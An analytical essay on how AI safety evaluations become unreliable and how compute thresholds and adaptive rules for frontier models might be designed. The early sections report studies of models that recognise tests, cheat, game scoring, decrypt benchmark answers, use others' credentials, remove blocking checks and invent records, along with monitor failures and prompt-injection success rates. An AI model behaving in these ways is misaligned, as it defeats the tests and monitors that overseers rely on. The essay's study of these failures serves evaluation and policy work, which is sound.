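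A model's belief about what the test was measuring seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised a test. The model succeeded in 46.1 percent of all runs, compared with 61.3 percent of those where it correctly guessed that it should respect warnings and only 22.8 percent of those where it thought it should resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads). The second guess is an understandable mistake, because a genuine warning inside a file can look like a planted instruction.

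Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially raised its success rate, and telling it the wrong one lowered that rate. This shows that beliefs about the objective can change behaviour, but not that they caused the whole gap. The test and production cases were only roughly matched, so the real warnings may also have been clearer or easier to follow.

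The awareness figures count only cases where a model wrote that it suspected a test. As Exame (2026) points out, they don't prove that any model deliberately hid an action. They may also miss cases, since Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without mentioning it. A study of six models, which mainly tested whether they respected warnings in one product, doesn't show that safety tests generally make models look worse than they are.

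A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can differ even between successive models. In a staged environment that tempted models to cheat, the experiment added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The result may also be consistent with OpenAI's, because the added line hints at what the test measures as well as revealing that it is a test.

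Counting how often models recognise tests is therefore not enough. Using a white-box method, Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for this effect.

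A biased test can still be useful for ranking models. OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in production. Predicting how often a model will misbehave is harder. If the gap between test and production results varies as much as it did in OpenAI's study, a model that scored 50 percent in the test might succeed 60 to 87 percent of the time in production, and a new model could fall outside even that range.

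### Tasks that last longer

Evaluators can delay saturation by choosing tasks with no fixed top score. For example, a model might have to make a program run as fast as possible, or train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. OpenAI already uses tasks like these to measure whether its models can improve AI. Evaluators can also score efficiency once success rates reach their maximum. ARC Prize counts actions as well as completed levels, and Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

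Open-ended scores are harder to interpret. A program that runs twice as fast is clearly better, but evaluators may not know how that relates to the risk of AI taking over a company's research. They also give a model more reason to exploit the scoring. In a programming task with known flaws, peralice found that Fable 5.2 moved work outside the timed part of the program. Evaluators therefore have to spend more time inspecting successful runs, especially the most impressive ones.

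Keeping tasks private protects a test from leaked answers. Answers to public tests such as BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web, often leak into papers, blog posts and programming forums, where a model can find them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) also describes unusual cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Encrypting a public answer key is therefore not enough if the model can find both the file and the means to decrypt it.

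Private tests are harder for outsiders to check for errors, and the corrections to FrontierMath show how common errors can be. Private tests also need new tasks over time, because people can leak the old ones and developers may learn enough about a test to train for it. Writing new tasks takes expert time, and replacing old ones makes scores harder to compare from year to year. If evaluators randomly replace a quarter of the tasks each year, about 56 percent of the original set will remain after two years and 32 percent after four.

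Evaluators can keep some tasks in every version of a test and use them to link scores across versions. But with 40 shared tasks and a success rate near 50 percent, chance alone can move a model's score by about 15 points in either direction. The shared tasks are also the oldest, so they are the most likely to have leaked or become too easy. Running old models on the new tasks gives a better comparison, if their developers still offer them. It can also change the apparent trend, as it did when METR revised its task set, so evaluators should publish the old and new estimates together.

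### Testing conditions

A good test report should include results from at least two harnesses, one that is the same for all models and one designed to get the best performance evaluators can from each model. The two runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 together cost about $45,000, and each new model or harness adds to the cost. Developers usually know best how to build a harness for their own models, so outside evaluators may need their help, but evaluators still have to check that the harness doesn't give the model unfair help.

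The report should also state the elicitation effort: how much money the testers spent, how many attempts they allowed, which tools they provided and whether they could fine-tune the model. Scores at several levels of effort are better still. If a model's score is the same at 10 and 100 times the original budget, more effort of that kind probably won't help. If it is still rising, a failure at the highest level is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Testing at 1, 10 and 100 times the original budget costs 111 times as much as testing at the original budget alone, so evaluators will probably have to reserve this for the most serious risks.

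Mowshowitz's account of biology tests on GPT-6.2 Astra shows why these details matter. OpenAI's tests found very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mix of gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. The evaluators may also have used different tasks or put in different amounts of effort, and readers can't tell these explanations apart without knowing how each test worked. But a full published account of how testers got a model to help with biology could be useful to an attacker. An evaluator might give a regulator the full account and publish only a summary of the tools, budget and access.

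Readers also need to know what restrictions an evaluator worked under. In its post on Sol, METR lists the versions of the model it received, including one without its usual safeguards, and says it could read the raw chain of thought. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

Tests that resemble real use make it easier to predict how a model will behave once deployed. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. When the new model calls a tool, a separate model simulates the tool's response using a copy of the original session's files and records. Mistakes in these responses can reveal that the situation is artificial. More capable models are better at noticing such mistakes, so developers have to keep improving the simulation, which makes results from different years harder to compare.

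Test runs should also be as long as real ones. After incidents with a model that worked for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Building tests from observed failures is less useful for failures that haven't happened yet, or that would be too dangerous to wait for.

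Access is a bigger problem for outside evaluators. User conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders generally can't obtain this evidence. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), calls for secure third-party access and for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. An outside team could choose the test and run it inside the developer's systems, so that no conversations leave them. The team would also need a way to check that the developer had given it a representative sample.

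### Testing the safeguards

Once a model can do something dangerous, the developer has to show that its safeguards would prevent the harm. Some tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. In a control evaluation, testers instead assume that the model will try to defeat the safeguards, and measure whether it can. They devise strategies for the model to try, often with help from AI. Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops these tests, compares them to a bank's precautions against dishonest staff. The bank doesn't need to know which employee might steal if its precautions would stop any of them.

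Testing safeguards directly can reveal faults that nobody would expect from the design. In a simulation by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19 percent of the records that contained a violation. Exame reports that when the monitor also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51 percent. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the reason or the number of records compared. In other tests, reading the chain of thought helped monitors find problems. A developer therefore can't assume that more information will improve a monitor, and has to test the exact arrangement it plans to use.

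Safeguard tests can also show large differences between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes a risk tracker from the security company Gray Swan. Across 15 prompt-injection attacks, the chance of a successful attack ranged from 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for an Nvidia model. But attackers can invent attacks that the test doesn't include. In the same tracker, Claude Opus 5.5 exploited flaws in grading at a rate of 4.1 percent, while peralice's tests of similar misconduct gave a rate of about 30 percent. A low rate in one set of scenarios is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in another.

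Adaptive tests are one response to this problem. OpenAI uses auditor agents that spend considerable computing power looking for misbehaviour and change the task after each attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then see whether its safeguards would catch the same behaviour. However, the auditors seek out situations in which a model fails, so their success rate doesn't show how often it would fail in ordinary use. Because the auditors also give each model different tasks, OpenAI turns their findings into fixed tests to compare models, and these tests can also become saturated or recognisable.

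The result of a control evaluation depends on the attackers. If the human testers are less inventive than the model, the safeguards may pass because nobody tried the strategy that would have defeated them.

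## Deciding which systems a rule covers

Control evaluations and long exploratory tests cost too much to require of everyone who trains a model, so a law that mandates them needs a trigger, a condition that determines which developers and models it covers. The EU and California both use training compute because developers can estimate it before training starts and because, for years, models trained with more of it were reliably more capable.

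### How a compute threshold works

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against attack. The developer can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities or number of users.

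These duties are now enforceable. The Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An amending regulation that took effect six days earlier delayed the rules for high-risk uses but not those for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The 10^25 figure dates from 2023. The Commission listed a review of it among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to a change and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

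In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, enacted later that year, uses the 10^26 threshold together with a revenue test.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain why compute appeals to lawmakers. Large training runs are expensive, so companies plan them carefully and know roughly how much compute they will use. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold also gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same, whereas it could lower a benchmark score without losing much real ability. A high threshold also spares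 small developers. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million.

### Calculating the total

For a standard language model, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that weight. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the Commission's guidelines that fits the formula, in which 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

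Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Its developer could use up to about 16.7 trillion tokens without crossing it. A law that relies on a numerical threshold has to set it somewhere, even though nobody would expect the last 1.7 trillion tokens to turn a safe model into a dangerous one.

The total also depends on what the developer has to count. An explanatory passage in the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by models). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. In the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, it added 14 percent. An extra 14 percent would raise the total in the example to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

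An outsider can check how much compute a training run used from the hardware. A chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second does about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week, so 10^25 operations would take about 5,300 such chips ten weeks at full speed. The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, while Biden's order also counted operations on whole numbers. Heim and Koessler recommend the broader wording because developers might one day train models with a different kind of arithmetic.

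### Falling compute for the same ability

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, training a model as capable as the one in the example would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 10^24 after two. By then, a developer could train a much more capable model and stay under the EU threshold.

The threefold rate is a rough estimate. Citing Epoch AI, Toby Ord writes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that better methods and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of training a model at GPT-4's level about fourfold a year. Heim and Koessler report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled every 2.1 years, or about 1.4-fold a year. Dividing fourfold by 1.4 leaves just under threefold for better methods. If better methods instead cut the computing power needed twofold a year, the model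 in the example would need 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP after two years, or 3.6 × 10^23 at fivefold a year.

Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that measured efficiency, and no agreement on which kind of performance to hold constant or at what stage to measure it. These choices can greatly change the estimate. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated how fast the cost of running a model at a given score on a general index was falling. The median estimate was 73-fold a year. Weighting the estimates by their precision gave 32,000-fold, but leaving out one score level reduced the weighted figure to 27-fold. These figures are for the cost of using models, not for training compute, but estimates of training efficiency also depend on the ability level researchers choose.

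A regulator could lower the compute threshold as efficiency improves, but the rule would then cover many more developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^24 operations cost about $700,000, which some universities and start-ups could afford. If the regulator keeps the threshold unchanged, the rule covers fewer small developers but more capable models go unexamined.

### Gains from reasoning training

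When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to an article Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Reinforcement learning for reasoning has since become much more important. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and its reasoning model o1 scored 77 percent. Scores on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark rose from 50 to 95 percent.

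Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though it isn't certain that o1 was based on GPT-4o. Adding 10 percent to the model in the earlier example would bring it to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the EU line. Some of o1's improvement also came from using more compute to produce each answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra training alone contributed.

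DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has already reached this level of ability with training compute below the threshold. It took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and matched o1's reported performance, according to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*.

Adding reasoning training to the compute total doesn't fully solve the problem, because how much each operation improves performance varies. In developing Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, but Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this didn't seem to improve performance much. A simple sum counts those operations the same as the ones that produced o1's gains. Leaving out reinforcement learning, as Heim and Koessler's method would, misses about half of Grok 4's training compute.

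### The argument over inference compute

A finished model can also do better if it uses more compute to answer. In his original essay, Ord argued that this could break the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds. He cited research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute often helps about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. This gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

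effective training compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute could perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 orders of magnitude), which Ord rounds to 10^27 in his example. A model well below the EU threshold could therefore perform like one well above California's.

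By October 2025 Ord had softened the claim, writing that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds. Models with more training compute can also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable ones will probably still be above the threshold. Extra inference compute also tends to stop improving performance at some point, although OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

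Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument against benchmark results in work from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty based on compute thresholds. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The larger factor would match Ord's rule almost exactly, while the smaller one would mean that inference compute is a slightly better substitute for training compute than Ord assumed.

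The disagreement is about how far developers can continue this substitution. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off in every period, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. That makes a 10,000-fold increase look much less useful than Ord's example suggests. But the number of tokens models can use before their scores level off has generally grown over time. The analysis also compares groups of models that differ in more than their training compute.

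Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day provide a closer comparison. The larger took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher on every benchmark. It gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller model on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but gained less than the smaller model on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. This pattern suggests that inference compute is a weaker substitute for training compute when tasks are harder. If the most dangerous tasks are also hard, this gives some support for keeping thresholds.

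### When thresholds remain useful

If a company gives all its customers more inference compute, a threshold can still identify most of the strongest systems, because they will probably use models above the threshold. It is much less useful when someone spends a huge amount of compute on a few tasks, such as planning a single attack. The attacker may be able to afford this because they don't have to serve millions of users, and a model below the threshold may be good enough. If the developer has published the model's weights, no provider can limit how much compute the attacker uses.

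Counting inference compute towards the threshold would be awkward because, as Ord points out, the law would then cover or exclude the same model depending on how people used it. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers instead declare the largest reasoning budget for each call to a model, and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. This would improve the tests on models the law already covers. But an agent can make hundreds of calls during one task, so the tests also need to cover the total budget per task.

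Inference compute can also be used for training, for example when a model writes synthetic data for its successor. The EU counts this compute towards the total, so the threshold can still apply to the resulting model. Ord is more concerned about a loop in which a developer gives a model extra time to think, trains a new model to produce the same answers directly, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and eventually played at about the level of a human professional without searching through possible moves. Ruiloba Portilla finds that language models are becoming cheap enough to run for such a loop, but has no direct evidence that a company has made one work.

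The AI Act might apply too late even if it counts the compute from such a loop. Ord notes that it requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market, and by then the company could already be using a much stronger model internally. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. This would help more with a large planned run than with many smaller rounds of training after it.

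### Distillation and decentralised training

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one. If a regulator counts only the compute used to train the student, a capable model can fall far below the threshold because most of the relevant compute went into the teacher.

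Counting the teacher's training compute as well would create a different problem, because the rule would then cover weak models. If a company trained a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and used it to produce twenty small models, all twenty would be above the EU threshold, even those that can do little more than sort emails. Caparelli Piochi suggests requiring developers to disclose where a distilled model came from. A regulator could then ask whether the student has kept any of the teacher's dangerous abilities, rather than rely on either compute total.

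Decentralised training, which spreads a run across many sites, makes the total number of operations harder for outsiders to verify, though it doesn't reduce that total or weaken its link to ability. If a developer splits a run of 10^25 operations equally among ten cloud companies, each sees only 10^24 and may think the run is well below the threshold. The developer still has to report the full amount, but the cloud companies can't check it unless they combine their records. If volunteers train a model together, it may also be unclear who has to report.

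### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend the compute threshold only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. More compute tends to mean better prediction of text, better prediction tends to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk, but none of these links is exact. Tests and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. US regulators assess polluted sites in a similar way, first checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and investigating further if it does.

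CERRE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, objects that compute thresholds are a significant shift away from the technology-neutral approach on which the EU originally based the AI Act. But Epoch AI, despite its criticisms, expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute, which may be enough to justify compute as a first filter.

This defence works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and the test results can then justify lighter duties, but a dangerous model below it may never be tested. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower, to allow for future improvements after pre-training. An EU threshold of 10^24 would have included DeepSeek-R1, but also many much less capable models.

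### Other triggers

Heim and Koessler compare compute with ten other measures. Developer spending isn't one of them, but some of the same tests apply to it. A useful trigger has to be known early enough, be hard to game, and keep its meaning when developers change how they build models.

| Trigger | When it is known | How a developer could game it | After an architecture change |
|---|---|---|---|
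| Training compute | Approximately, before training | Leave some kinds of compute out of the total | Still countable, but its link to ability may change |
| Measured abilities | Once there is a model to test | Choose weak tests or make the model underperform | Keeps its meaning if testers can bring out the model's best performance |
| Developer size or spending | Before training | Divide the work among several companies | Unaffected |
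| Number of users | After release | Count accounts in a favourable way | Unaffected |
| Perplexity | During pre-training | Choose text that the model predicts well | Works only if the system still predicts text |

Measured abilities indicate danger more directly than compute does, but they make a poor first filter because every developer would have to run expensive tests to find out whether the law required them. Heim and Koessler also warn that companies could choose convenient tests or deliberately build models that do badly on them. Abilities are more useful at the second stage, or as grounds for adding a model that the first filter missed. Ord notes that the EU could move towards ability-based triggers under the existing AI Act, while California couldn't under SB 53.

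The number of users is a rough guide to how many people a fault could affect. The EU uses it for large online platforms, which face extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users. But a threshold based on user numbers comes too late if a model causes harm inside the company or is stolen before release. It also wouldn't catch a model that only one attacker uses.

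Perplexity is known earlier, but it largely misses gains made after pre-training.

A trigger based on the developer avoids many of the problems with counting a model's training compute. A law that covered any company spending more than a set amount a year on AI development would apply to teacher and student models made by the same company, models the company uses only internally, and systems that keep learning after release. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which operations belong to which model, or when an updated system becomes a new one. Spending is a better basis than revenue because a new company can train a powerful model before it sells anything.

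The main weakness of a spending threshold is that a small company can build a dangerous model, perhaps by distilling one from a larger company. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. At the fourfold yearly rate Ord cites, the same money would buy a training run 16 times as effective after two years, while a fixed amount of compute would become about nine times as effective at a threefold rate. A spending threshold would therefore need revising even more often than a compute threshold. The regulator would also have to combine the spending of companies under the same ownership, or a developer could avoid the rule by dividing its spending among them.

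Combining triggers can cover some of these gaps, depending on how the law combines them. A rule that applies only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, as SB 53's strictest duties do, leaves out a well-funded new company with a large model and few sales. A rule that applies when a developer meets either condition would catch that company, but would also cover more models that are harmless. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with measured abilities to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used.

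A rule would probably last longest if it covered developers whose AI spending is high or who have a model that used a lot of compute, and let the regulator add others on evidence of dangerous abilities. The spending condition would still work if architectures changed, and the compute condition would catch some newcomers early. A small company with an efficient method could still go unnoticed until somebody tested its model.

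The initial duties would have to be light, because a broad rule covers many developers who pose little risk. The rule could first require developers to notify the regulator and secure their models, and require expensive evaluations only for models that show worrying abilities. Regulators also have limited capacity. According to Stan, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began, too few to examine tens of models in depth at once.

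## Writing rules that can be revised

Spending and compute limits both go out of date, so whoever writes one into law also has to decide how to change it later.

### How a rule becomes locked in

Lock-in usually develops gradually. Suppose a legislature wants companies to know what their AI agents are planning. Reading the chain of thought is the best method available that year, so the law defines a monitored system as one whose written reasoning is reviewed by a second model. The regulator checks compliance by measuring the share of reasoning text reviewed. Companies buy software that produces this figure, auditors train staff to check it, and customers start asking for a certificate of compliance. When later models do more of their thinking without text, the share can stay at 100 percent while the review reveals less and less about what the agents are planning.

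By then, many people have reasons to keep the test. Companies know they will pass it, whereas a new one would cost money and they might fail it. An official who drops a familiar test may get the blame for the next accident. Audit firms would have to retrain their staff. These firms are also about to become more important. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. Auditors could be the first to notice that a test has stopped working, but only if their job includes checking for that.

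Slow amendment makes these problems worse. The EU's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. The news site Observer describes AI as evolving on an 18-month cycle. If that is roughly right, an amendment that took as long as the original law would be two cycles behind when it took effect.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it based companies' duties on what people would use a system for. A system that screens job applicants would face strict requirements, and a spam filter would face almost none. The Commission wanted the rules to last as technology changed, so it regulated uses rather than particular technologies. But the draft did not address general-purpose models. One such model can screen applicants, filter spam and write software, and a company that builds a product on it may be unable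 to find or fix a fault in the model itself.

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) traces how the gap closed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit where Uuk works, and others pointed it out in a public consultation in August 2021, 15 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of member states, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. France developed the idea during 2022, and by the end of that year the member states had agreed that providers of such systems should have some obligations. The European Parliament proposed a tiered regime in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December. Late in the process, France, Germany and Italy argued that the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology itself, but the final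 law placed duties on model developers, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk.

Critics of the EU see this as a failure. They say legislators built a law around fixed uses just before a technology without fixed uses arrived, and were unprepared for ChatGPT. The early warnings don't entirely help the EU's case, since it had been told about the problem, and Uuk agrees that ChatGPT made the problem politically impossible to ignore. The Commission couldn't enforce the rules on models until August 2026, five years after the consultation. Observer adds that the EU then delayed its own deadline for duties on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

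Uuk sees this as adaptation, because legislators found a gap in the proposal, added rules to fill it, and created an AI Office that can refine the details without amending the law. The office has more than 125 staff and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. Uuk's institute was among those that gave the warning, so it has some interest in telling the story this way, but the sequence of proposals supports Uuk's account.

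Timing matters more than either account suggests. Negotiators could add a chapter on models because the law was still a draft. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, they would have had to amend a finished law that companies were already preparing to follow. So the history is good evidence that European legislators can respond to a new technology while negotiating a law, but much weaker evidence that they can revise one after passing it.

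### Tools for revising a rule

Legislators can provide for revision in several ways, which differ greatly in speed.

| Tool | What it can change | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the law | Anything | Months to years | Can weaken the rule as easily as update it |
| Delegated act | Details that the law lists | Three to six months after adoption | Somebody has to start the process |
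| Code of practice | How companies show compliance | Months | Companies can decline to sign |
| Technical standard | Tests and procedures | Often years | Industry has a strong influence |
| Mandatory review | Nothing directly | Usually yearly | Legislators can ignore the advice |
| Sunset clause | Whether the rule continues | On a fixed date | A deadlocked legislature loses the rule |
| Standing supervision | What the regulator asks each company | Days or weeks | Costly, and supervisors may get too close to companies |
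| Executive discretion | Access to a particular model | Days | Hard to predict or challenge |

A delegated act lets the Commission change specified parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The AI Act allows this for the compute threshold, so that the figure can keep up with improvements in algorithms and hardware efficiency. After the Commission adopts the change, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The threshold could therefore change within months, but only once the Commission decides to act. The Commission can also add high-risk uses to the Act's list, but only within areas the list already names.

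The Code of Practice for general-purpose models contains more of the technical detail. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft it. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, companies that don't follow the Code have to show the AI Office that they comply in some other way. The European Commission encourages companies to sign by focusing its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. Most major developers have signed, although Meta declined and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

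The first two drafts of the Code had no plan for updating it. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage proposed quarterly updates and a grace period letting companies follow a version up to one quarter old. He also wanted the EU to revise the trigger for classifying a model as a systemic risk with each update, because changing who the duties apply to can make them too heavy or too light. Under the Act, the AI Office encourages reviews of the Code as appropriate, with no fixed interval.

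Technical standards can be more precise. Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them for high-risk systems. Under the Act, a company that follows the approved standards is presumed to meet the matching requirements. But companies supply much of the expertise, which gives them influence over political choices such as how much risk is acceptable. The standards also took longer than planned, which was one reason the high-risk duties were delayed. Because a standard usually prescribes a particular test, it can itself create lock-in.

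Some laws require officials to look for outdated definitions. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" by January 2027 and every year after. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature still has to pass them. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider each year whether to amend its lists of high-risk and prohibited uses. These reviews make it harder for legislators to claim they weren't warned, but the 2021 consultation shows that they can still delay after a warning.

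A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This puts pressure on legislators to act, but if they can't agree, the public loses the protection. A safer design would apply the expiry date only to the approved method. In the monitoring example, the duty to monitor agents would be permanent, but official approval of chain-of-thought review as sufficient would expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it. If it expired, each company would have to show that its own monitoring still worked.

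Amending a rule quickly doesn't necessarily improve it. The regulation that delayed the EU's high-risk duties took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force. Making a law easy to update also makes it easier for companies to lobby for weaker requirements, so a fast procedure should at least require the regulator to publish its reasons and evidence.

### Supervision and executive discretion

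Supervisors can ask new questions without waiting for the rules to be revised. Bank supervisors in the United States receive regular reports, meet managers, and can demand documents that aren't listed on any standard form. If a supervisor of AI companies had similar powers, it could ask about a design change the week it happened, including how much computation the new model does between tokens, even if the law didn't mention such computation.

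Close supervision takes a lot of people. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising five AI developers would take 75 to 100 people, compared with the 36 in the EU's evaluation unit. Close contact also increases the risk of regulatory capture, in which officials come to favour the companies they oversee, perhaps because they share the companies' outlook or hope to work for them. Supervisors also get most of their information from the companies, whose staff can avoid leaving a record by talking in person.

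Executive discretion is even faster, because no statute has to define a dangerous architecture or ability first. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models. According to Observer, the department acted within days of the models' release and lifted the controls about three weeks later. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

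The speed came from using a law written for another purpose, which Ramzanali and Lenhart call "regulatory debt". They compare it to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make each later change harder. They also cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making. Informal talks that end one restriction give the next developer no standard to work towards. Observer argues that companies can plan for a demanding law more easily than for a power that officials may suddenly use after years of disuse.

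The episode helped persuade Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to propose a standing body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US securities brokers. Developers would submit their models voluntarily at first, and review would become a condition of market access once the process had been shown to work. Such a body could revise its tests faster than Congress could. But Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and that a government agency approves its work. Without both, an AI version would have little power over a company that disagreed with it, and companies would have a lot of influence over the tests they were paying for.

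Emergency powers seem useful for dangers that no rule covers, if the powers expire quickly and the government has to publish its reasons. They are a poor substitute for supervision, because officials who intervene for three weeks learn much less about a company than a team that follows it for years.

### Technology-neutral rules

Legislators can also reduce the need for revision by writing rules that don't specify a method. The EU adopted this approach for telecommunications in 2002, and the framework largely remained workable as networks changed. An equivalent rule for AI might require developers to detect agents that are planning serious harm. This requirement would still make sense if models stopped reasoning in text.

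Deciding what counts as detection is difficult. Until a regulator, standards body or court decides, companies have to pay lawyers to guess, which OpenAI can afford more easily than a start-up can. Britain has no general AI law and relies on existing regulators for finance, personal data and telecommunications. Observer notes that nobody can yet say which of them would be responsible for agents that don't fit within any one regulator's remit.

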